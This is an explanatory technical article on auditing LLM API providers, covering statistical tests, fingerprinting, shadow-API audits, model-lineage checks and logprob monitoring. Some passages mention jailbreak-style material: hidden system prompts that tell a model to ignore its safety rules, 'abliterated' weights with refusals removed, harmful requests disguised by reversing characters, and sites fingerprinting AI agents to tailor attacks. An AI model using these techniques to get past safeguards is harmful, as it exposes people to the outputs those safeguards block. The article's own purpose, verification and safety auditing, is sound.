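### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a practical method that needs only text from the service. They measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which both have the same character, so "flood" and "blood" score 4. A function like this, which scores the similarity of two texts, is called a string kernel. If both sets of answers come from the same model, an answer from the service should resemble the reference answers as much as these resemble each other. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far this fails to hold. In its squared form it is

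MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

where p and p′ are independent answers from the reference copy, q and q′ are independent answers from the service, k is the similarity score and E is the average.

Suppose the reference copy gives a one-token answer, "Yes" with probability 0.6 or "No" with probability 0.4, while a substitute gives each with probability 0.5. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two reference answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, two substitute answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches a substitute answer with probability 0.5. The squared discrepancy is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02.

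If the provider sends only 20% of requests to the substitute, the service answers "Yes" with probability 0.58, and the squared discrepancy falls by a factor of 25, to 0.0008. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% false alarm rate, the tester would then need about 9,500 answers each from the service and the trusted copy, compared with about 380 each when every request goes to the substitute. A provider that substitutes less often therefore saves less money but is much harder to catch.

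A permutation test shows whether a discrepancy is larger than chance would explain. The tester pools the answers from the service and the trusted copy, splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes the discrepancy, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original discrepancy is larger than 95% of the recomputed ones, the tester reports a mismatch, with a 5% false alarm rate.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on five models, asking each to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages for up to 50 tokens. With about ten samples per prompt, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, which biases the choice of tokens so that the text can be recognised later. The test detected even brief fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, from changes in the Wikipedia continuations.

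Those quantization results came from comparing tokens, but most services return only text. Comparing characters instead gave the test less power. On Llama 3.1 8B, it still detected a 4-bit copy every time, but it flagged an 8-bit copy in only 7% of trials, barely above the false alarm rate of 5%. It nearly always detected a completely different model, but was less able to tell apart close relatives such as the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1.

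In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine providers, all serving Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both a 32-bit and a 16-bit reference copy, since customers commonly accept either precision. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference copy as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Its answers also varied too little, possibly because Perplexity ran it at a lower temperature than the testers had requested.

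These results are more than two years old and cover only the endpoints tested. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, although the researchers didn't share the results with any of the providers before publication. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, so its endpoints may have passed without running at full precision.

### Why quantization is hard to detect

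To examine this weakness further, Cai and colleagues first trained text classifiers, programs that learn to recognise a model from its style, on 10,000 answers from each version of a model. Similar classifiers can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but these distinguished a model from its 8-bit version with an accuracy of only 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing.

The MMD test did little better. Against 8-bit copies of smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%. It worked better on larger models, but when Cai and colleagues mixed the answers so that only 20% came from the 8-bit copy, its power fell to about 5%, the rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

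This result doesn't contradict the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported, which is a median over several kinds of change, including 4-bit quantization and watermarking. Their results for 8-bit copies were also poor when they compared characters. A verifier should therefore check a test's power against the particular substitution they suspect, because an average can hide a near-total failure.

### One answer per prompt

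The MMD test sends the same prompt several times, which is unlike ordinary use and so could give the tester away. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which the ICLR conference published in 2026, found a way to need only one answer per prompt from the service. Their reference copy does most of the work:

1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the service, once each.
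2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the reference copy.
3. Score every answer. At each token, the reference copy ranks all possible next tokens by probability. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear in the answer, so unlikely words raise it.
4. For each prompt, find where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores.

If 30 reference scores are lower than the service's and none are equal, the service's position is 0.30. An honest service is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so its 100 positions should be spread evenly. If the service uses words that the reference copy ranks as unlikely, the positions bunch up near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures unevenness as

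ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest position. With 100 prompts, it compares the sorted positions with 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on.

Zhu and colleagues measured each test's power at substitution rates from 0 to 100% and averaged the results. Against 4-bit copies, the rank test averaged 39% for Gemma 2 9B, 59% for Mistral 7B and 64% for Llama 3.2 3B. The MMD test averaged 21%, 50% and 63% on the same models. Neither test did well against 8-bit copies, where the rank test averaged 5% on two of the models and 13% on the third. Both were much better at detecting hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, and the rank test averaged at least 86% there.

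The test needs only 100 requests to the service but 10,000 answers from the reference copy. Generating those answers takes little time with a model of 9 billion weights, but it could be expensive with a model a hundred times larger.

### Allowing for honest differences between providers

Both tests assume that an honest service runs exactly like the reference copy. But providers choose their own default temperatures and cutoffs, add system prompts, and penalize repetition, often without documenting these choices. A tester who allows for all of them has to tolerate larger differences, and may then miss a provider who substitutes a few answers.

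In *API-TAIL* (October 2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues proposed a test to distinguish partial substitution from a change of settings. They reasoned that a change of settings shifts all the answers a little, while partial substitution makes a few very strange and leaves most unchanged. The test corrects for the overall shift, then counts the strange answers that remain.

It measures strangeness by surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reference copy gives a token. In the flood-insurance example, "Yes" had a probability of 73% and a surprisal of 0.31, while "No" had a surprisal of 1.31. The average surprisal is 0.58, so "Yes" is 0.27 less surprising than average and "No" is 0.73 more. Over many tokens from the same model, these differences should roughly cancel out. The test adds them up for each answer and divides by their expected spread to get a score:

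z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Next, it finds the temperature at which the scores of all 200 answers add up to nearly zero, and it counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on this count, Mei and colleagues ran the reference copy in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations with different temperatures, cutoffs, penalties, system prompts and precisions. They chose the limit so that none would fail more than about 5% of the time. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven out of 200.

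The researchers checked the false alarm rate on 26 real endpoints that they had classified as honest, serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B. No endpoint failed more than 6.9% of the simulated audits. But when the legitimate configurations did not include penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits of short answers.

Mei and colleagues then simulated dishonest providers by replacing 10% of the answers with ones from another model. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length, and the median detection rate was 99%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Mei and colleagues had to adapt the MMD and rank tests to tolerate the same legitimate configurations, and the adapted tests detected no substitutions in the main comparison.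 A version of the MMD test closer to the original also detected nothing, even when 25% of the answers were replaced.

The previous release of the same model was much harder to detect. When Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform supplied some of the longer answers, the test's power never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests. The list of legitimate configurations determines which differences the test tolerates. Because that list includes 8-bit and 4-bit weights, the test is the wrong choice for a customer who has paid for full precision.

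### Using the developer's service as the reference

Running a reference copy is not always practical. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, needs at least 16 GPUs in the standard setup that *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes. The paper's test, which Tencent released in August 2026, instead uses the developer's own service as the reference. It needs log probabilities from that service but only text from the provider under test.

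One part of the test uses 12 prompts that ask the model to pick a digit at random, sometimes with stated odds. The tester sends each prompt to the provider 50 times and compares the frequencies of the digits with the reference probabilities, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q(i) · log( q(i) / p(i) )

Here q(i) is the share of the provider's answers that chose option i, and p(i) is that option's probability in the reference. If the provider splits 0.5 to 0.5 and the reference splits 0.6 to 0.4, D is about 0.02. Wu and colleagues smooth the frequencies, subtract the amount that chance alone would produce, and average the results over the 12 prompts. At DeepSeek's prices, the 600 one-token answers cost about a third of a cent.

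A fault that appears only occasionally, for example because one of the provider's servers is misconfigured, may not show up in an average. The other part of the test therefore collects 20 long answers and measures how far the average surprisal of each is from the value expected under the reference. Wu and colleagues ran both parts on seven services offering the July 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. They also gave each service the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench.

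| Service | Average divergence on digit prompts | Largest deviation in 20 long answers | Terminal-Bench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.001 | 0.035 | 48 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.029 | 45 |
| Ark | 0.159 | 0.029 | 53 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.020 | 38 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.050 | 52 |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.035 | 46 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.060 | 33 |

All six outside providers failed the digit test, but this is weak evidence of cheating. The only service that passed was DeepSeek's own, which Wu and colleagues had compared with itself. They had no outside provider that they knew to be faithful, so the study doesn't show how much divergence different software or an added system prompt would cause. Digit choices may be especially sensitive to such differences.

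A larger divergence also didn't mean worse performance. Aliyun diverged by far the most but passed nearly as many Terminal-Bench tasks as DeepSeek, and Ark passed more. DigitalOcean had the most extreme long answers and the fewest passes, but 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, so it may just have been slow.

### Comparing tool calls: the Kimi K2 vendors

Some customers care less about word frequencies than about whether the model still does its job. Moonshot AI built a test for this after users complained that Kimi K2 handled tool calls unreliably on other companies' services. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider (or "vendor") and checks whether it calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. The score is

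F1 = 2 × (requests on which both call a tool) / (provider's tool calls + Moonshot's tool calls)

If Moonshot's service calls a tool on 1,000 requests, the provider's service calls one on 900, and both call one on 750 of the same requests, the score is 1,500/1,900, or 79%.

Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61% to 72% similarity in 2025. Even Moonshot's own service doesn't score 100% against itself, because the model's answers are partly random. In repeated runs in November 2025, it averaged 84% for the K2 0905 version and 76% for K2 Thinking, so Moonshot accepted scores above 80% and 73% respectively. Of the 15 other K2 0905 deployments in that month's results, only Groq (70%) and Nebius (51%) fell short. Nebius made about half as many tool calls as Moonshot.

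Moonshot also measured how many tool calls had the correct format. Its own service scored 100%, while Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud and Together all scored 72% to 73%, as did SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. vLLM scored 76%. The similar scores suggest a shared software problem, and the vLLM project describes a likely one. Moonshot's service includes a component called the Enforcer, which lets the model call only the tools listed in the request, and vLLM had no equivalent. A provider could therefore have run the correct weights and still failed about a quarter of the format checks.

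### Providers that recognise the test

All these tests can fail against a provider that recognises test prompts, answers them with the genuine model and uses a cheaper substitute for everyone else. Fixed public question sets are the easiest to recognise. Wu and colleagues point out that keeping the questions secret only delays the problem, because the questions may leak or the provider may work them out from repeated tests. Their own digit prompts hardly look like normal traffic, and the researchers don't claim that the test would work against a provider that recognises it perfectly.

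Zhu and colleagues make their test look like ordinary use by sending real user questions, each only once. API-TAIL does much the same. This removes the most obvious clues that a test is under way, but Zhu and colleagues haven't tried their test against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

A customer may be better placed than a professional auditor to run this test. API-TAIL scores answers directly, without generating reference answers for each prompt, so the insurer could save a random sample of its policyholders' real questions and score the answers later. The provider couldn't serve the genuine model for these tests without also serving it to the policyholders the insurer wants to protect. The insurer would need permission to use the conversations this way and would have to know every instruction its own software added.

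In the NeurIPS version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues concluded from their experiments that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable". They recommend secure hardware instead. The later work hasn't overturned this conclusion for 8-bit copies or for providers that adapt to tests. But the conclusion is too pessimistic about providers that swap in an entirely different model and don't know which requests are tests, since API-TAIL can often detect the swap even when it affects only one request in ten. If the provider lets customers fix the random seed, replaying the same random choices can also reveal much smaller differences, as a later section explains.

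### Ruling out innocent causes

A failed test shows that the service and the reference copy behave differently on the chosen prompts, but not that the provider has swapped the model. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI found that many of the strange benchmark scores users had reported came from misused sampling settings. Its newer test suite checks the settings first and continues only once they are right. This saves money, since the full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

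The tester should also first check how often the test gives false alarms. Zhu and colleagues compared the same models on two types of GPU. The MMD test detected a difference in 8% to 14% of trials, although they had set the false alarm rate at 5%. The rank test did so in 6% to 9%. A tester who also finds more false alarms than expected should raise the threshold for detecting a difference before using the test to accuse anyone.

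| Innocent cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The service ignores the requested temperature | Send a few prompts repeatedly at temperature 0 and at 1, and see whether the answers vary more at 1 |
| The provider applies penalties or cutoffs by default | Set them explicitly, or run the reference copy with the same values |
| The provider adds a system prompt | Read the documentation, look for extra prompt tokens, and give the reference copy the same text |
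| The service formats its text differently | Compare the raw answers, including spaces and line breaks |
| The provider uses another permitted precision | Run a reference copy at each precision that the contract allows |
| The provider has an older release of the model | Test that release as a second reference |

A missing space can make a test report a mismatch even when a service is running the correct model. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test reported a mismatch every time. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and invalidated the comparison. Once they restored the space, the MMD test reported a mismatch in only 21% of trials. The rank test had reported a mismatch in 19%.

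An added system prompt has a larger effect because it changes what the model writes. One provider documented that it added its own instructions, and API-TAIL still flagged its endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A customer may have good reason to object to those instructions, but that is a different complaint from being sold the wrong model.

Template faults are harder to find because the customer usually doesn't see the finished prompt. The vLLM engineer tracked down Kimi K2's missing turn marker, described earlier, by writing the complete prompt by hand and sending it to a simpler endpoint that didn't apply a template. Most of the failures disappeared. The engineer then found that vLLM was also turning empty messages into a fragment of code that ended up in the prompt. Outside testers can use the same method if the provider offers an endpoint that accepts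 raw text.

If the mismatch remains after these checks, the tester can try to reproduce it. For example, if the insurer suspects that its provider has quantized the model to 4 bits, it can test the service against both a 4-bit reference copy and the full-precision one. If the service's answers repeatedly differ from the full-precision copy's but not from the 4-bit copy's, the insurer can make a specific accusation and send the provider the prompts, settings, times and raw answers. The provider can then check the requests against its own records and may still find an explanation that the insurer couldn't have tested.

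## Identifying the model behind a closed or anonymous service

An insurer that buys an open-weight model can download the same model and compare answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-5, and if a service hides its model's name, a tester doesn't know which model to download. A verifier can still compare the service's answers with those of known models, collected through the developers' own endpoints. If a reseller claims to offer GPT-5, the verifier can use OpenAI's endpoint as the reference. If the service doesn't name its model, the verifier has to collect answers from many candidates and look for the closest match.

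### Why asking the model its name fails

A language model generates its name like any other text, from its training and any instructions in the prompt, because it can't look up the label on its weights file. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 recent models to identify themselves, ten times each. Only 20 of the 250 answers (8%) named the exact model. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered "gpt-4o-mini", an OpenAI model, all ten times.

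A wrong name is poor evidence that a provider has substituted another model, since even DeepSeek's own endpoint can return one. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4 and Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. It attributes such mistakes mostly to training on text generated by other models, typically OpenAI's.

A model giving the right name proves little either, because a provider can put that name in the system prompt. Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama, from Meta, and all three then identified themselves correctly much less often. Without that instruction, the models gave at most their family and developer. When asked for technical specifications, such as the number of weights or whether they were quantized, they were right less than 5% of the time and often refused or made up a value.

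Reasoning models seem to identify their own family more reliably. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four of them named the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. The family name alone doesn't help a customer who suspects that a reseller is serving GPT-5 mini as GPT-5.

### Recognising a model by its answers

A behavioural fingerprint summarises how a model answers chosen prompts. The tester sends the prompts to every known model, usually many times, and either trains a classifier on the answers or computes a distance between each pair of models. The tester then sends the same prompts to the unknown service and looks for the best match among the known models.

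A prompt is useful for identifying a model if different models answer it differently, but the same model answers it similarly when its system prompt or temperature changes. LLMmap uses eight prompts. "Who created you?" works well even though many models answer incorrectly, because their wrong answers differ. Harmful requests also help because each model has its own way of refusing. An existing program turns each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a small neural network combines the eight lists and picks a model.

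Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on answers from 42 model versions, each under 75 configurations, and tested it with system prompts not used in training. It identified the correct version 95.3% of the time, or about 90% with answers to only three prompts. Its accuracy was lowest for Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with closely related ones, such as another company's fine-tuned version.

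Those models are now old, but fingerprints also work on newer ones. Yan and colleagues use multiple-choice questions that have no correct answer. When they asked for a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek V4 Flash chose red in all 20 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue in all 20. They recorded how often each of 25 models picks each option, and score a candidate model m by

L(m) = P(x₁ | m) × P(x₂ | m) × … × P(xₙ | m)

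where x₁ to xₙ are the service's answers. If model A gives three observed answers with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and model B gives them with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, then A scores 0.504 and B scores 0.06. Ten questions identified the right model 99% of the time. The questions can also pass for a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so a malicious site could identify the model behind a visiting AI agent and choose an attack to suit it.

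### Fingerprints from single tokens

The test in *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) needs even less text. When asked to pick something at random, models tend to favour certain answers, and these differ from model to model. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. The full test has 40 prompts, made up of ten such tasks in four languages, including picking colours and cities and flipping coins.

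To compare two models on one prompt, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence D from the previous section:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two models' answer frequencies on a prompt with the average of those frequencies. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the models never give the same answer. If one model always says 42 and the other says 42 half the time and 47 the rest, the divergence is 0.31. The distance between two models is the average divergence over all the prompts.

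Bruckner tested 165 models through the reseller OpenRouter for $34.44 in total. Two halves of the same model's answers had a median distance of 0.140, compared with 0.463 for different models. A verifier can accept a claimed identity if the distance is below some threshold. The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors.

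| Prompts | Answers needed, at 15 per prompt | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

The audit with 240 answers costs a few cents at most, so auditors can repeat it often. But even a 7.3% error rate is high for making accusations. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the full test would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 that served the right one. It is better suited to choosing which endpoints to examine more closely.

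The real error rate may also be higher, because these figures come from comparing a model with itself on the same mix of providers. When Bruckner compared the same model at two providers, the median distance rose to 0.227 and the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The study also left out models that can't turn off their hidden reasoning.

### Why tool choices can be a better test than text

Fingerprints that depend on exact wording can fail when a provider adds its own system prompt. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models with unchanged weights and varied only the system message, which was a single space, a short standard sentence, or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. The two-sample MMD test described earlier wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 trials, and the rank test did so in 8. The single space alone made the MMD test fail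 on three of the five models.

AgentProv compares models by which tools they choose rather than by their wording. Each of its 20 test tasks offers several equally suitable tools, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email. The tester runs every task 50 times on the service and 50 times on a trusted reference, then adds up the squared differences in how often each tool was chosen and applies a permutation test to the total. The tools appear in random order, so a habit of picking the first one doesn't matter. An audit takes 1,000 requests to the service and usually costs well under a dollar.

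The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and never rejected a model compared with itself. In 15 trials with added system prompts, on five models with fewer than 2 billion weights each, it wrongly rejected the model once (7%). With so few trials, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 30%. The test also worked on nine closed OpenAI models, with OpenAI's own endpoint as the reference. OpenRouter's versions of all nine passed.

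Because the test tolerates system prompts, it can miss hidden instructions that a customer may want to know about. A reseller can also pass by substituting another model for only some requests. The test did not detect the substitution when Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini on half of the requests.

### When the right model is not on the list

A classifier that must choose from 42 models will name one of them even if the service runs a 43rd. In the example with models A and B, an unlisted model C might give the three answers with probability 0.95 each, but a tester with no record of C would still report A. This closed-list error is easy to miss because the report looks the same as a correct one. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) notes that most earlier work on attributing text to models assumes a fixed list of candidates.

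To avoid naming the wrong model when the right one isn't listed, a test can return "none of these" if even the best match is poor, but reducing mistaken rejections of listed models makes it miss more unlisted ones. Yan and colleagues hid five of their 25 models from the list and asked 30 questions. With the threshold set to reject about 5% of listed models by mistake, the test classified 89.9% of the unlisted ones as unknown. This fell to 79.7% when they reduced mistaken rejections to 1%. LLMmap's add-on for spotting unlisted models was right about 82% of the time.

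Recognising an unlisted *version* of a listed model is much harder. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish 237 configurations of 25 open models, most of which differed only in temperature, system prompt or quantization. They asked each configuration for random sequences of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and measured how the sequences departed from randomness. With 32 requests, they correctly identified listed configurations 77% of the time. When a tenth of the configurations were missing from the list, the test detected only 41% of the missing ones, and 77% of the configurations it flagged as unlisted were actually on the list.

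Some of the configurations were "abliterated", meaning that somebody had edited the weights to stop the model refusing harmful requests. LLMmap usually identified these as the original model, which is the intended result, because it is designed to recognise a model even after it has been modified. But a regulator who relied on that match would apply the original's safety results to a model without its safeguards.

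### What an audit of shadow APIs found

Researchers have been buying from services whose models they couldn't identify. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, which resell closed models in regions where the developers don't offer them and don't document where they send the requests. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time of writing.

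Zhang and colleagues tested three of the resellers between September and December 2025. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. The team added newer models to LLMmap's list and compared each endpoint with the developer's own. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed because the closest match was a different model. Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from it.

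Chance can't explain that many failures. On six test endpoints whose models the team knew, the fingerprint check wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time, which would mean fewer than one false alarm in 24. It is less clear what the failing endpoints were running. Six matched a smaller or less capable model, as one would expect from a reseller cutting costs. But four matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini, which cost-cutting doesn't easily explain.

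The matches for GPT-5 also look doubtful. At two resellers, the closest match was GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, yet these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest. It is hard to believe that GLM-4-9B could come so close, since Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3.33% when the team ran it on the same contest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well on standard tests, but a closed-list error seems likelier, meaning that a stronger model missing from the list was answering.

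An endpoint can also pass the identity check and still perform badly. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers, all of which had passed the fingerprint check for that model. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. The resellers' answers matched Google's almost equally often, on 49.57% to 49.65% of questions, so they may have shared a supplier or a fault, but the data can't show which.

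The paper distinguishes divergence from evidence of substitution. A drop in accuracy, a change in response times or a failed MMD test shows only that an endpoint doesn't behave like the official one. The authors call evidence "consistent with model substitution" only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they say the match supports that conclusion without proving it. They make no claim about the resellers' intentions or the 14 services they didn't test.

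A difference between a reseller's answers and the official service's can by itself spoil a safety study. In one test, the team disguised harmful requests by reversing their characters and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google but about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher using a reseller would have reported that the model was safer than it was.

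### Naming an anonymous model

Some developers release a model under a codename before they announce it. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) counts 20 such releases from nine companies in 2025 and 2026. One of them, Ox Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026, free and with no developer named. Users tried about 300 prompts to make it reveal its identity but got no credible result.

Xi relied on details that are harder to disguise than writing style. Only six of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue had the same limits on input and output length as Ox Alpha. Next came the tokenizer. If two models cut text into tokens in the same way, their token counts for the same prompt should differ by a constant, which comes from the hidden instructions that each provider adds:

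(Ox Alpha's count) − (candidate's count) = constant

For GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the difference was 75 tokens on every text in the main test. Short prompts alone would have been misleading, because three unrelated models also showed a constant or nearly constant difference on them. On a wider set of texts, the difference for those models varied, for one of them between 69 and 77. GLM-5.2 uses the same tokenizer as GLM-5.3, so the token counts couldn't separate the two, but the length limits pointed to 5.3.

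Xi's measurements date from 23 August, three days before Z.ai revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. This is a good result, but it is a single case, and the evidence that the prediction came first is Xi's own dated log. Xi recommends that future testers publish a hash of their prediction before the announcement. The method also allows the answer "cannot attribute", which is sometimes correct. For example, another anonymous model had gone more than eight months without an official name.

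### Testing whether one model descends from another

A company may say that it trained a model from scratch when it actually fine-tuned somebody else's. A hash can't settle this, because any fine-tuning changes the file, and so does reordering the hidden units. With both sets of weights, a tester can compare quantities that such disguises leave alone. The small network used earlier to show the effect of reordering was

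y = 5 · max(0, 2x − 1) + 7 · max(0, 3 − x)

Multiplying each unit's input weight by its output weight gives 10 and −7. Swapping the units changes only the order of these products. Doubling the first unit's input weight and offset and halving its output weight turns the first term into 2.5 · max(0, 4x − 2), but the product is still 10. Light fine-tuning might move the values to 10.2 and −6.9, while a separately trained network would probably have quite different ones. In a large model, the tester can compare many such values, but also needs to know how closely they agree between models known to be unrelated, because models with similar designs may have similar values anyway.

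Investigators with access to the machine but not the weights file may be able to recover the weights from its memory. ZEN, a tool from Georgia Tech, takes a snapshot of a running AI system and compares its weights and code with a database of open models. According to the university, it traced all 21 models in a test to their origins, including some that differed from the original by more than 83%. Like LLMmap, it can trace a model only if the original is in its database.

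Most outsiders can see only the service's answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses prompts for which the original model prefers one of two tokens, and counts how often the suspect model prefers the same one. It sets the threshold for a match by testing unrelated models. For example, if unrelated models agree with the original on 55% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a suspect that agrees on 90% is very unlikely to be unrelated. *SetPrint* (2026) instead makes the same change to the prompts for both models and compares how their answers shift.

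A model's answers can identify its parent only if later training was light enough. Wang and colleagues studied three Hermes models fine-tuned from different Llama and Mistral models, and found that each one's tool choices were still more like its own parent's than like those of the other two parents. But Bruckner found that an Nvidia model with a documented Llama origin was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, so its answers would have pointed to the wrong parent.

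Bruckner's most striking result is hard to judge. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the model's single-token fingerprint was only 0.141 from that of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. Two samples from the same model are typically that close, and samples of the same model from two providers are usually further apart. Comparing 165 models produces 13,530 pairs, so a few close matches by chance would not be surprising, but this distance is far below the usual range for different models.

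Bruckner presents the match as a statistical finding, not an accusation of fraud, and lists innocent causes for such anomalies, such as updated weights, permitted quantization and caching. These would better explain a model's drift from its own reference than its resemblance to another company's model. A routing mistake at OpenRouter could explain the match, and perhaps heavy training on Qwen's answers could too. Bruckner did not contact the companies before publishing, so the paper doesn't include Writer's account. Writer could answer the question by letting an auditor compare the two models' weights.

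## Watching a service for changes over time

A customer who can't identify a model can still find out whether it has changed. Monitoring means repeatedly sending the same requests to an endpoint and comparing the new answers with earlier ones. It needs no reference copy or list of known models, so it also works for closed models. However, it can't show whether the endpoint was serving the right model at the start. If the insurer's provider had served a 4-bit copy since the first day, every later check would match the baseline, and a switch to the full-precision model would be flagged as a change.

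Cost matters more here than in a one-off audit because the checks must be repeated indefinitely. DailyBench, which ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day, shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A customer might accept that price, but the testing would be hard to extend to hundreds of endpoints.

### Tracking log probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, then ignores the token and saves the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates, on endpoints that return them. Fine-tuning or quantizing a model typically alters all of its weights, so it should shift these numbers a little even for a meaningless prompt. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, did only about one percentage point better than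 "x".

Log probabilities fluctuate from one request to the next because of the rounding effects described earlier, so the method compares averages. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the earlier responses and bᵢ is its average in the later ones, the difference between the two sets is

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of tokens. Suppose "Yes" and "No" average −0.31 and −1.31 on Monday, and −0.35 and −1.22 on Tuesday. The differences are 0.04 and 0.09, so S is 0.065. As in model equality testing, a permutation test then shows whether chance could explain a value that large.

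Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some get between 1 and 512 steps of further training, while others have a share of their weights removed or random noise added to their weights. The researchers applied TinyChange to five open models with up to 8 billion weights. They scored each method by its AUC, which is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one and is 0.5 for random guessing.

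| Method | What it compares | AUC | Hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Log probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Share of correct answers to 100 questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the costs differ more than 2,000-fold. Model equality testing does poorly here because many of the alterations are tiny, and Gao and colleagues designed it to catch larger ones, such as a different model. Logprob tracking could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It had more trouble with LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. TinyChange contains no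 quantized models or new system prompts, so the AUC doesn't show how well logprob tracking detects those.

### What hourly checks found in 2025

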